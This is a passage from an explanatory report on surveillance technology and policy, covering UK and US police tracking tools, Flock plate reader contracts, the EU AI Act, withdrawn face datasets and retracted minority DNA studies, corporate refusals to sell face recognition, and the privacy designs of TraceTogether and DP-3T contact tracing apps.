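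A new app called "find and profile", which the British AI company Faculty helped to develop, looks for drivers whom police don't already suspect. It needed no new cameras, because it searches existing records for journeys that resemble "county lines" drug dealing, in which gangs move drugs around the country by road. Wilding and Hymas reported in *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Telegraph, that a regional crime unit in north-west England tried it first, with Home Office money. Three of the nine regional units in England and Wales now have it, and police plan a national version.

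An invented example shows why wider use would be harder to get right. Suppose the app checks 10 million journeys in a day, of which 500 are drug runs. If it catches 400 of these and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest, it will also flag about 1,000 innocent drivers. Only

400 / (400 + 1,000) ≈ 29 per cent

of the flagged drivers would be carrying drugs. As with Clearview's matches, much would depend on how well officers checked before acting.

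Chief constable Chris Todd, who chairs the police chiefs' data board, said the pilot uses a very small part of the number-plate data, is separate from the national system and has an ethics panel. He added that police may consider using it for other crimes if it succeeds. The police chiefs' own data protection assessment allows for collecting millions of registrations. The pilot targets a serious crime, so it is not function creep by itself, but the officials running it have already written down how it might expand.

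Open bidding doesn't guarantee a public debate in Britain either. In 2024 a police procurement body offered a contract worth up to £20 million for face recognition software, and Big Brother Watch complained about government secrecy over AI in *£20,000,000 tender for UK-wide facial recognition technology has been uncovered* (2024). The public can't even find out who buys advertising data. When Citizen Lab asked British police forces about Webloc, five said they held no information on it and 39 would neither confirm nor deny it.

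### Do the tools reduce crime?

Police value these tools for saving time in urgent cases. Denver's Flock system alerts officers within about 15 seconds when a wanted car passes a camera, and the city credits the cameras with 352 arrests and 250 recovered stolen vehicles. Even officials who want tighter rules tend to find the cameras useful. Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, called them an "incredibly effective crime-fighting tool" while restricting their use (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*). Penlink says its customers use its products to find kidnapped children and fight human trafficking.

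The arrest figures show that the cameras were involved in cases, but not how many of those cases police would have solved without them. Studies that compare places with and without the cameras give better evidence. In a randomised trial in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and colleagues (2011) found that patrols with plate readers in crime hot spots had no detectable effect on crime. That trial used a few readers on police cars, so it can't show what a dense network of fixed cameras does. It also measured crime prevention, and a camera might help police solve crimes without deterring any. For ordinary CCTV, Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research in 2019 and found a fall in crime of about 13 per cent, with the largest effect in car parks.

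The case for buying advertising data is weaker. The Texas Observer contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none could point to court records that mentioned the surveillance tool Tangles. An ACLU lawyer concluded that either the tool was a waste of money or police were hiding its use from the courts. Either could be true, or police may simply use it for early leads and then build the case on other evidence. In Pinal County, one analyst had used it only a few times.

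By August 2026 the Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers searching licence plate databases without authorisation, often to follow wives, girlfriends or former partners. A San Jose officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she was.

### Local approval laws

Some American cities require police to get city council approval before acquiring new surveillance technology. Under San Diego's TRUST ordinance, proposals also go to a privacy board. In December 2025, San Diego police signed an agreement for a free one-year pilot of Flock Nova, which combines license plate records, video, emergency calls and police files in one search tool. The board didn't know about the agreement until Axios showed it the contract (*San Diego police quietly signed new Flock tech deal*, 2026).

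Police said Nova was exempt because it analyses data from technology the city had already approved. They also said they had not activated it and no longer planned to, for lack of resources. The exemption makes some sense, because a council can't vote on every software update. But as the British app shows, a new way to search old records can change what police do more than an extra camera would. The law was supposed to restrain the police department, yet it let the department, rather than the privacy board, decide what counts as exempt.

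Councils can also lose control of surveillance technology after they approve it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, councillors backed plate readers by 6 votes to 3 in February 2025, then asked in September for a reassessment before the police deployed them. In October they learned that the readers were already running and voted unanimously to have them turned off, according to Cambridge Day (2025). Other councils may have no formal power over such purchases. After police in New Bedford, Massachusetts, bought 20 Flock cameras, the council's lawyer was still working out whether the council could intervene, as The New Bedford Light reported in 2026.

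These laws largely don't cover private buyers. In Fort Worth, Texas, Flock put up cameras on public land for neighbourhood associations without city permits, according to KERA News (2024). Police can often search what private cameras record if the owner agrees.

### Cities that dropped Flock

Cancelled contracts have had a clearer effect. A campaign group counted more than 130 cities in 20 states that had ended their contracts with Flock by September 2026. That is less than 3 per cent of the more than 5,000 communities Flock claims as clients, although the number of cancellations may also deter new customers.

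Data sharing was a common reason for cities to end their contracts with Flock. Santa Cruz and other California cities discovered that Flock's national network had received their data without officials' knowledge, although state law restricts such sharing, according to Michigan Public (2026). 404 Media found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose, although ICE had no contract with Flock. Mountain View, also in California, switched off its cameras on 2 February 2026, and its council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026).

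In February 2026, Denver's auditor refused to countersign a new contract with Flock for license plate readers, and Mayor Mike Johnston decided to replace the company with Axon, which already had a $27 million contract for the city's body cameras and Tasers, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The council approved Axon's plate readers by 7 votes to 6 on 31 March. The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026) reported that the vote came before the city's surveillance task force had written its rules.

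Even so, the pressure led Denver to get 50 cameras instead of 111, limit storage to 21 days instead of 30, and opt out of data sharing in its contract. But police may still search the Flock cameras of homeowners' associations and businesses that let them, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor’s office requests delay on Axon ALPR contract vote*. Boulder, Colorado, also put its contract out to competitive bidding while keeping plate readers. Such cities dropped Flock more because of the company than because they objected to tracking cars.

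Flock has reduced its default storage period from 30 days to seven. At about four sightings a day, that would cut the searchable history of a driver like Schmidt from about 120 records to 28. But police can keep records longer by exporting them before the system deletes them.

### State and federal limits

Missouri's new rules, which Kehoe set by executive order in September 2026, require officers to give a legitimate purpose for each search and agencies to audit searches every month. Such rules depend on someone reading the reasons officers enter. One American officer's stated reason became the headline of Collins (2026), *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone’*. An auditor might notice that entry, but a false case number would be harder to spot.

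Wyoming legislators have considered a stricter bill that would require police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it was relevant to an active investigation or a violation of the law. Police could still get alerts about stolen cars, but they would have almost no history to search. That would keep an officer from looking up where an ex-wife had been last week, but it would also keep detectives from looking back for a car that nobody suspected at the time.

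Federal limits on buying location data have mostly failed. In 2023 an internal Department of Homeland Security report found that ICE and other parts of the department had broken federal law in their purchases. ICE said it had stopped using the data late that year. CBP told Senator Ron Wyden it would also stop buying the data, according to Techdirt's *Docs Expose CBP’s Use Of Ad Data To Track People’s Movements*. A bill to ban such purchases passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate. In September 2025 ICE bought Webloc, and it has since asked other vendors to demonstrate advertising data tools, according to Project Salt Box's *To locate targets, ICE turns to the industry tracking Americans' phones*.

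In 2025, Montana became the first American state to pass such a law. It stops government bodies there from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. This closes the gap that *Carpenter* left, but a state law can't bind ICE.

Apple may have done more than Congress to limit the phone data that brokers can sell. Since 2021 it has required apps to ask permission before they use an iPhone's advertising ID, and 96 per cent of American users refused, according to EFF. This reduced the supply of data for every buyer but did not end it, because brokers turned to apps that need a phone's location to work, such as weather and navigation apps.

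### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any of these laws by banning some uses outright. Since 2 February 2025, nobody may build or expand a face recognition database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or CCTV, which is how Clearview AI got its gallery. Police may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile. They also may not use live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and national law must already allow it.

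The ban on live face recognition still allows police to run face recognition on recorded footage, under lighter rules, so a force could identify demonstrators in the evening, after a march, instead of during it. Number plates and advertising IDs are not biometric data, so the face recognition bans don't cover plate readers or Webloc. The main European limit on both is data protection law. Citizen Lab considers it unlikely that this law allows apps to pass on their users' data for government surveillance.

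The AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. Member states insisted on this because the EU treaties leave national security to them. The exemption can matter in countries such as Hungary, whose intelligence services renewed their Webloc licences in March 2026, along with an AI package for Tangles that includes face recognition. The Act offers little protection if a government can call monitoring the opposition a security matter.

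A separate exemption covers AI systems that developers build solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Without it, a university might need legal advice before comparing two ways of recognising a face. But it also means the Act applies only after researchers have chosen the problem, collected the data and published the method. If a company then uses the method in a product, only the product has to comply.

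The rules for permitted but "high-risk" systems, which include much police and border technology, require risk management, human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effect on people's rights. They were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed to postpone the rules for this group to December 2027. Existing AI components of Eurodac and the EU's other large border databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

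It is too early to credit the Act with changing many police purchases. European regulators had already found Clearview's collection of photographs illegal under data protection law, and the rules requiring police to document and test other systems before using them don't take effect for another year.

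## 2019 to 2026: datasets withdrawn, papers retracted and products withheld

The EU's AI Act does not regulate most research, so limits on what scientists collect and publish must come largely from universities, journals, conferences and companies. Since 2019 these institutions have taken down datasets, retracted papers and refused to sell to police, usually after the data or the method had spread.

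### Two datasets taken down

One day in March 2014, eight cameras each spent 85 minutes recording students as they walked between classes at Duke University in North Carolina. Together they captured about 2,000 people in more than 2 million frames. The researchers wanted to test programs that follow several people from one camera's view into the next. In 2016 they presented the recordings as DukeMTMC, short for "multi-target, multi-camera", and let anyone download them. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019).

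Duke's ethics board had approved a more cautious plan to record in a "defined indoor space" and give the data only to researchers who asked for it. Press reports in 2019 prompted the university to investigate, and it took the website down on 25 April. Carlo Tomasi, the computer scientist who had supervised the work, apologised in a letter to the student newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). Tomasi wrote that posters at the entrances had given contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and that nobody had asked. He also wrote that the research was about the motion of objects, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other", and that the team had no interest in identifying anyone. That is hard to reconcile with a 2017 follow-up paper, in which the dataset's creators mentioned "surveillance and security applications" for tracking groups of people.

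The 2017 paper is one of more than 100 that Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher in Berlin, used in *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) to find out who had worked with the recordings. The users included SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, which supply Chinese police, as well as two Chinese military academies and a project linked to the US Department of Homeland Security. Nearly half of the uses that Harvey and a colleague verified came from China.

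Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, released in 2016, contained about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, which Microsoft had copied from the web without asking them. It came with a list of a million names so that other researchers could collect pictures of the rest. One group with links to SenseTime did so and added about 7 million pictures of 285,000 people. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) counts 798 journalists among the supposed celebrities, and several prominent critics of surveillance were on the list of names.

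Microsoft removed its dataset of celebrity pictures in 2019, after the Financial Times reported on it. Engadget (2019) noted that Microsoft had refused to sell its own face recognition to police in California, but researchers at a Chinese military university had already used the pictures in a paper they wrote with Microsoft staff. Microsoft said that an employee who had since left had run the site for academic purposes, according to Futurism, and that "the research challenge is over". It didn't ask anyone to stop using the pictures, and its own researchers used them in another paper in November 2019.

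### How a derivative outlives the original

A derivative dataset is a copied, filtered or relabelled version of an older one. DukeMTMC-ReID, for example, is the most popular derivative of Duke's recordings.

1. The Duke team published its video together with a file that gave each person a number and marked where that person appeared in the picture.
2. Another group used this file to cut out the people and sort the cut-outs by number. A program could do all of this, so nobody had to label anything by hand.
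3. The group published the cut-outs under a new name and for a new task, person re-identification, which means recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras.
4. Others trained neural networks on the cut-outs. A trained network no longer needs the pictures it learned from.

When Duke shut its website, it removed only the original files. The later copies were on other people's computers, and Duke had no list of who had them because it had let anyone download the data without asking. The new task, re-identification, was also closer to police work than the old one. A group that made a similar derivative, *DukeMTMC4ReID*, attributed the boom in re-identification research to the task's "broad use in security and surveillance applications".

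Even a conscientious community would struggle to delete a dataset once it has spread. If *n* people hold copies, and each independently deletes theirs with probability *q*, the chance that no copy survives is *q*^*n*. By 10 June 2019, people had downloaded MS-Celeb-1M from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, 44 times. If those downloads went to 44 people, each with a 90 per cent chance of deleting their copy, the chance that all would do so is 0.9^44, or about 1 per cent.

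### What nearly 1,000 papers showed

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* provides the best evidence on what the withdrawals achieved. It was written by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), who started with a list of 54 datasets of faces and people and studied three closely: DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Labeled Faces in the Wild. For each one, they listed the derivatives they could find, searched for papers that cited the original or a derivative, and read a sample (946 papers in all) to see which data the researchers had actually used.

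They found 41 derivatives, including datasets and families of trained networks. Twenty-one made the data usable for a new application, and seven added labels such as gender, race or "attractiveness". Both withdrawn datasets remained in use. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, researchers used DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times in 2020, the year after its removal, and MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times. If the sample was typical, the totals for that year were about 370 and 270.

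In an earlier count, published in the October 2020 blog post *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the team found at least 135 papers that used Duke's data and came out after June 2019. At least 116 of them relied on derivatives. Some researchers must have finished their experiments before the website closed, so the number overstates how many chose to ignore the withdrawal, though this is a weaker explanation for the papers published in 2020. Neither count shows how many papers would have used the data if Duke had left it online, so the removal may have deterred some researchers.

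Researchers still use Microsoft's pictures. *MSConv* (2025) describes a face recognition method trained on a cleaned-up version of the collection, with 5.1 million images of 93,000 people. *How Private is Private?* (October 2026) used another version, along with MegaFace, to test methods of disguising faces. The paper aims to protect privacy and acknowledges that the people pictured never consented. It directs anyone who wants the images to the original providers, but Microsoft and the University of Washington no longer supply theirs.

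Part of the problem was that the datasets were withdrawn quietly. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a review of six prominent withdrawals, in which the creators of three datasets, including these two, gave no explanation. Tomasi did explain, but in a student newspaper that a computer scientist in Beijing or Zurich was unlikely to read. According to a framework summarised in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), a withdrawal notice should give the reasons, a timetable and rules for later access, and should ask authors to confirm that they are not using a withdrawn version.

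### Licences

Researchers who release data usually try to control its use with a licence. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and forbade people to pass on the data or anything derived from it. Yet Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories offering networks trained on it, and only three carried the non-commercial restriction. Taking the dataset down also removed Microsoft's licence from the web, which made its conditions harder to find.

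It is unclear whether a licence on photographs also covers a network trained on them. When a developer asked about this online, one person replied that nearly everyone assumes it does not, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues found 14 such discussions and called their evidence anecdotal, which is fair, since companies rarely disclose what they trained a product on.

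Non-commercial terms are also poorly suited to preventing surveillance. DukeMTMC's licence barred commercial use, but police forces and armies are not commercial users. Labeled Faces in the Wild had no licence. Companies submitted 3 of the 38 results on its public scoreboard before 2014, and 41 of the 49 after 2016. The dataset's creators added a disclaimer in 2019, twelve years after release, warning people not to rely on the test for commercial products.

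Some researchers now try to forbid surveillance outright. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) presents a dataset for image search and says its licence rules out biometric and privacy-invasive applications. The paper admits that "a determined adversary could ignore license terms". The licence it names is a standard Creative Commons one, the same type that Duke used, and its text restricts commercial use but not biometrics. Any ban on surveillance would therefore have to come from the separate misuse policy.

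Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) list forbidden uses. The research collaboration BigScience wrote one in 2022 for its language model BLOOM that forbids using the model to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. Nobody seems to have measured how often users obey them. A developer who suspects a police supplier of a breach would have to find out what is inside the supplier's product and then pay for a lawsuit.

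### Papers on the DNA and faces of Chinese minorities

Yves Moreau, a computational geneticist at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has spent years asking journals to retract studies of Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. Chinese authorities have collected DNA from nearly everyone in Xinjiang and Tibet, and Moreau argues that nobody there can freely refuse. According to Nature's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (2024), 60 per cent of 96 papers that Moreau and others had challenged had at least one author from a police or other law enforcement body.

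By January 2024 publishers had retracted 12 of them. The next month the journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted another 18. *Ethics in editorship* (Veltman, 2025) gives an inside account. Moreau had written to the editor in March 2021, and eight members of the editorial board resigned that summer because the journal had not acted. Joris Veltman stayed to press for an investigation, waited almost three years, and resigned once the papers were retracted.

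The journals' reasons were mostly about consent and paperwork:

| Study | Time since complaint | Outcome | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA of Tibetans, *PLOS ONE* | 3 months | retracted, 2023 | unresolved doubts about consent and ethics approval |
| DNA of nearly 38,000 men, *Human Genetics* | 18 months | retracted, 2021 | doubts about consent |
| 18 DNA studies, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* | almost 3 years | retracted, 2024 | consent documents inconsistent with the research |
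| Face study, IEEE | not given | retracted | underlying data not accessible |
| Faces of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students, Wiley | over 4 years | expression of concern, not retracted as of March 2024 | doubts about when the photographs were taken |

The Wiley paper is the closest to surveillance. The researchers took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at a Chinese university and found that a T-shaped region of the face was good for predicting ethnicity, according to Coda Story. In 2019 Wiley defended the paper as "about a specific technology, and not an application of that technology". This is the neutral-tool argument again, and it fits poorly because the researchers had recommended face recognition for "border control, customs check, and public security", as Needham reported for Reuters. Curtin University in Australia, where one of the researchers worked, found that he had not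 obtained ethical approval or informed consent, and the university repeatedly asked for a retraction, according to Belot (2021), in *Curtin University lobbies for retraction of unethical AI study*. Wiley removed the university's name from the paper. Wiley's latest notice, *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024), concerns whether the researchers took the photographs in 2014 or earlier.

Journals have good reason to rely on consent, because editors can check it against documents, whereas the future use of a method is a matter of opinion. But a team with its consent forms in order could still publish the same technique. The journal *Genes* reviewed seven of the challenged papers, accepted the authors' documents and retracted none of the papers. Signed forms may also be weak evidence of consent in Xinjiang. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist who spent 15 months in detention there, told *Nature*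 that he had signed letters agreeing to give blood because prisoners could not refuse.

The retractions limited outsiders' access to some of the data. The publisher feared that someone could use the data attached to the 18 papers to identify the participants, so it removed that data. The DNA profiles from the *Human Genetics* paper were in a Berlin database that police around the world consult, and anyone could still search them when The Intercept published *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* (2021). By October 2023 the database had removed the profiles collected for that paper, but it kept thousands of others the paper described because they came from earlier studies that no journal had retracted. As with DukeMTMC, withdrawing one publication did not remove material already released under another name.

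Retracted papers also continue to circulate. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) traced 397 randomly chosen retracted papers from all fields and found that 212 had been cited a year or more after their retraction. The study could not reliably determine how later authors had used the papers, so some of those citations may be warnings.

None of this took anything away from the Chinese police, who had helped write many of the studies and presumably kept their samples. Moreau's stronger argument is that journals should not reward such work with the prestige of international publication. Springer Nature, MDPI and IEEE did introduce or strengthen consent requirements between 2019 and 2021. Moreau's clearest success came earlier, in 2016, when he persuaded the European Society of Human Genetics to oppose a Kuwaiti law that required DNA from every citizen and visitor.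 Kuwait abandoned the law the following year.

### Leaving the field, and conference rules

Joseph Redmon, one of the best-known researchers in computer vision, left the field in February 2020, but others kept developing YOLO. Two months later Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues released YOLOv4, which was faster and more accurate, and in June the company Ultralytics released its own YOLOv5. They didn't need Redmon's help or permission because the code was free. His example may have led other researchers to choose different topics, but that would not be visible in the published record.

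In the same month as Redmon's announcement, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, told authors that their papers must discuss the broader impact of their work. It also set up an ethics panel, which soon considered two papers that used Duke's recordings. *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss* (2020), a paper on person re-identification, had impressed all four reviewers, but the panel said that no accepted NeurIPS paper should use DukeMTMC. According to NeurIPS's review, the conference accepted the paper on the condition that its authors remove every result based on the dataset, state that Duke had withdrawn it and repeat the work on other data. The paper appeared after they did so. The panel made the same recommendation for *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (2020), after a reviewer pointed out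 that Duke had taken the data down a year before.

This was far more effective than Duke's withdrawal because the researchers had something to lose. But it protected the students in the recordings, not the people a re-identification system might later follow. The reviewers also urged the researchers to acknowledge that such systems are typically built for surveillance, and an improved system was then published.

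In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its compulsory impact statement with a checklist that includes questions about social harms, consent and data licences, and it still required the checklist in 2025. Under its current code of ethics, authors should not use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. The code also warns against using surveillance to predict protected characteristics such as race. ICML, another large conference, has required an impact statement since 2024, but its template includes a ready-made sentence for authors who feel that nothing needs highlighting, so the requirement is unlikely to change anyone's research. Researchers can avoid all these rules by posting a paper online without submitting it to a conference.

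### Companies that said no

In 2011, Eric Schmidt disclosed that Google had withheld a face search tool, one of the earliest such refusals. He said it was the only technology Google had stopped in this way, and he worried about how people might misuse it. But the decision covered the product, not the research behind it, and Google published its FaceNet method in 2015.

Affectiva came out of the MIT Media Lab, where its founders had worked on reading facial expressions, partly to help autistic people. According to co-founder Rana el Kaliouby, the investment arm of an intelligence agency offered about $40 million in 2011 if the company would turn to security work, and the founders declined. Affectiva instead sold its software mainly to advertisers, who used it to watch volunteers' reactions, and later to carmakers, who wanted to detect drowsy drivers. Smart Eye, a Swedish firm in the same business,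 acquired it in 2021. Declining the investment seems to have shaped what Affectiva built, although other companies went on to offer emotion recognition for security.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, three large companies announced limits within four days.

| Company | Announcement in June 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | end of general-purpose face recognition products | a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
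| Amazon | one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service | extended in 2021 with no end date |
| Microsoft | no sales to US police departments until a federal law regulates the technology | no such law; tighter rules for all customers from 2022 |

All three companies made limited commitments. IBM said that its £54.7 million contract with the Home Office was not for general-purpose face recognition and didn't support mass surveillance. Amazon's pause applies to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, and exempts searches for missing people. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to sort through images. Amazon denied that this broke the pause. Microsoft's promise covered police departments only in the United States. In 2022 it began to vet customers for its face recognition service and withdrew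 features that estimated a person's emotions, age and gender.

### Delay and replacement

The 2020 refusals did little to keep face recognition from American police, who mostly bought it from other companies, such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had reportedly been paying about $7 a month for its searches. Amazon's pause took away a cheap and easy service, which matters most to small departments that would struggle to justify a large contract. But Clearview was offering free trials at the time, so even those departments had an alternative.

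Google's decision probably led to a longer delay. In 2011 very few companies had both the photographs and the skill to build a face search for the general public, and about five years passed before NTechLab's FindFace offered something similar in Russia. Clearview followed in 2017. Google's decision accounts for only part of the gap, because the technology was still poor in 2011. The delay was still useful, because the European data protection law under which regulators later fined Clearview only took effect in 2018. A company that had launched a face search in 2011 would have had seven years to become entrenched before then.

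Refusing to supply a product therefore delays surveillance when few others can supply it, and a dataset is usually easier to replace than Google was as a supplier. The NeurIPS paper had to drop DukeMTMC and redo its work, and it was still ready in time for the conference.

### The case for publishing openly

Supporters of open publication can point out that it allowed outsiders to discover most of these problems. Harvey found the military and police suppliers among DukeMTMC's users because they had published papers. In 2023 an outside researcher found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an open collection of links to 5 billion captioned pictures. Its creators took it down and issued a cleaned version the next year. They had also offered a tool for people to find pictures of themselves and request their removal, though the website has since gone offline, according to *A Common Pool of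 Privacy Problems* (2025). Outsiders cannot inspect SenseTime's or Clearview's private collections in this way.

Withdrawal can also hide evidence. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who exposed offensive labels in a widely used image dataset, complained that when a dataset used to train systems in daily use disappears, researchers can no longer study what those systems learned. Withholding data also does least to restrain the most powerful users. SenseTime could collect its own pictures much more easily than a university group testing ways to disguise faces.

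These are good arguments for open papers and open documentation, but weaker ones for letting anyone download recordings of students. Harvey's method worked only on users who published, and a Duke spokesman admitted that the university had "no way of knowing" how everyone else had used the data. Under the plan the ethics board approved, Duke would at least have had a list of names. The US government kept such a list for Tatt-C, a collection of tattoo photographs, many of them from prisoners. Nearly 30 institutions had to file a formal request for the collection. Although these records didn't make the research any less useful to police, EFF (2020) could later use them to write to a recipient about the dataset's ethical failings.

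Several groups are now working on artificial faces, which may let researchers publish test data without exposing anyone. This would deal with the consent problem that troubled Duke, the journals and NeurIPS, but face recognition programs tested on these faces would be just as good at recognising real people. The Luxembourg Army paid for one of these projects, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026).

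## 2020 to 2022: two designs for contact tracing and what police could get from each

The owner of a public dataset can rarely get it back, but the people who built phone apps to fight COVID-19 could decide in advance what data would exist. Contact tracing means finding people who have recently been near an infected person, so that they can get tested or stay at home. In 2020 governments wanted to use phones for this, and engineers offered them two designs.

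Both designs used Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones, and kept a list of encounters on the user's phone. They differed in who could match an entry on that list to a name. Since the apps had much the same purpose, they come closer than most cases to showing the effect an early design choice can have.

### TraceTogether

Singapore's Ministry of Health released TraceTogether on 20 March 2020.

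1. A user registered a phone number and, from June, a national identity number. The government's server stored these details with a permanent user ID.
2. The server made temporary identifiers for the phone to broadcast. *Epione* (2020), a paper on private contact tracing, gives the formula as *T* = *E*(*k*, ID ‖ start ‖ end). The server joined the user's ID to the start and end of the period in which the identifier was valid, then encrypted the result with a key *k* that only the server held.
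3. When two users were close together, their phones exchanged identifiers. Each phone stored the ones it received, without any location, and deleted them after 25 days.
4. If a user tested positive, the ministry collected the list from that person's phone. The server decrypted the identifiers and looked up the phone numbers, and contact tracers called the people concerned.

The identifiers changed regularly, so users couldn't learn each other's names, and a stranger with a Bluetooth receiver couldn't follow one phone for long. The government had the key, so neither protection applied to it.

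Engineers usually call TraceTogether's design centralised, although people's contacts stayed on their phones until someone tested positive. Only the key and the register of users were held centrally, but these were enough to decode any contact list the government obtained. TraceTogether does not fit the description of centralised systems in Hoepman's (2020) *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, which says they register everyone's contacts in a central database, whether or not anyone is infected.

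Singapore also developed a small wearable token for people without a suitable phone. It had no internet connection, so officials could read its data only if the user handed it in. *Factsheet* (2020), from Singapore's digital ministry, presented this as a safeguard. It is a good one against hackers, but police can order people to hand over their tokens.

### DP-3T and the Apple and Google system

A group of European academics led by Carmela Troncoso, of the Swiss university EPFL, left a consortium that was working on a centralised design and published an alternative called DP-3T in April 2020. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions of it.

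1. Each phone starts with a random secret number, called a seed. Every day it calculates a new seed from the previous one, *SK*ₜ = *H*(*SK*ₜ₋₁), where *H* is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.
2. The phone calculates the day's identifiers from the day's seed. If each lasts 15 minutes, it needs 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 of them, which it broadcasts in random order.
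3. Nearby phones store each identifier they receive, with the signal strength and the day, and delete it after 14 days.
4. A user who tests positive can agree to upload the seed from the first day on which they were contagious. The upload includes nothing about the people they met. The phone then picks a new random seed.
5. Every other phone downloads the uploaded seeds, recalculates the identifiers and looks for them in its own list. If it finds enough close contact, it alerts its owner and nobody else.

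Users don't register, so there is no list of names to match with the identifiers. The server only passes on seeds from infected people. Troncoso and colleagues designed the system to protect users' privacy even if a government seized the server or demanded its contents in court.

Apple and Google announced a similar system in the same month and built it into their phones' operating systems. Their version generates a new random key each day, which is safer than the simplest DP-3T version, where anyone who copied one day's seed could calculate the identifiers for later days. According to Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), identifiers change every 10 to 20 minutes. After a match, the health authority's app receives the day of the contact, its duration, the signal strength and how the infected person was diagnosed, but not the person's identity.

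### What police could get after two people meet

Suppose Anna and Ben, two strangers who use the same contact tracing app, share a café table for half an hour. A week later, police suspect Ben of a robbery and want to find the woman who sat with him.

| What police have | TraceTogether | DP-3T or Apple and Google |
|---|---|---|
| The server, if neither has tested positive | both users' phone and identity numbers, and the decoding key, but no record of the meeting | nothing about either of them |
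| The server, after Ben tests positive and uploads his data | Anna's phone number and the time of the meeting | Ben's random seed or keys, with no name and no contacts |
| Ben's phone only | an identifier that police can't read by themselves | a random identifier that nobody can trace to Anna |
| Ben's phone and the server's key and register | Anna's phone number and the time of the meeting | no such key or register exists |
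| Ben's phone and Anna's phone | the same, from either phone | evidence that the two phones were close together |
| Either phone a month later | nothing, as the phone has deleted the record | nothing, as the phone has deleted the record |

If police had both phones, they could in principle recalculate the identifiers Anna's phone had broadcast and look for them on Ben's. This is verification, because police must already have found Anna. TraceTogether also allowed identification, because its key and register made it possible to get from the record on Ben's phone to the phone number of someone police had never heard of.

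According to *Digital Contact Tracing Service* (2020), reading the identifiers stored by the Apple and Google system requires root access, meaning full control of the phone. Police may be able to get that on a seized phone, and the forensic tools described in *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) can often extract many other kinds of data, including locations. Detectives might learn more about Ben's friends from his messages than from any contact tracing app. TraceTogether would be most useful for finding strangers like Anna.

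Whoever held TraceTogether's key could also have identified users without seizing a phone. Troncoso and colleagues note that someone who records the identifiers broadcast at a particular place can use such a key to link them to users' permanent IDs. At a protest, for example, police with a receiver and the government's help could have listed the TraceTogether users in the crowd. Under DP-3T, they could have tracked only people who later reported an infection, and only for the days when those people were contagious.

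The decentralised design also has a privacy problem. A technically skilled user can modify the app to record exactly when each identifier arrives. If one later turns out to belong to an infected person, the user may remember who was nearby at the time. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concluded that DP-3T leaked too much about infected users to the public. Identifying infected people this way is harder in the centralised design because users can't compare their lists with published seeds.

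Another version of DP-3T reduces the problem by hiding which identifiers came from the same phone, but it requires larger downloads. When Germany had 6,294 new cases a day, each phone would have downloaded about 17 megabytes a day, compared with 0.2 megabytes for the simplest version. The leak was a fair reason to hesitate over DP-3T, but it mainly reveals infected people to others who were near them, one encounter at a time. A government with TraceTogether's key could decode entire lists.

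### Singapore's promise

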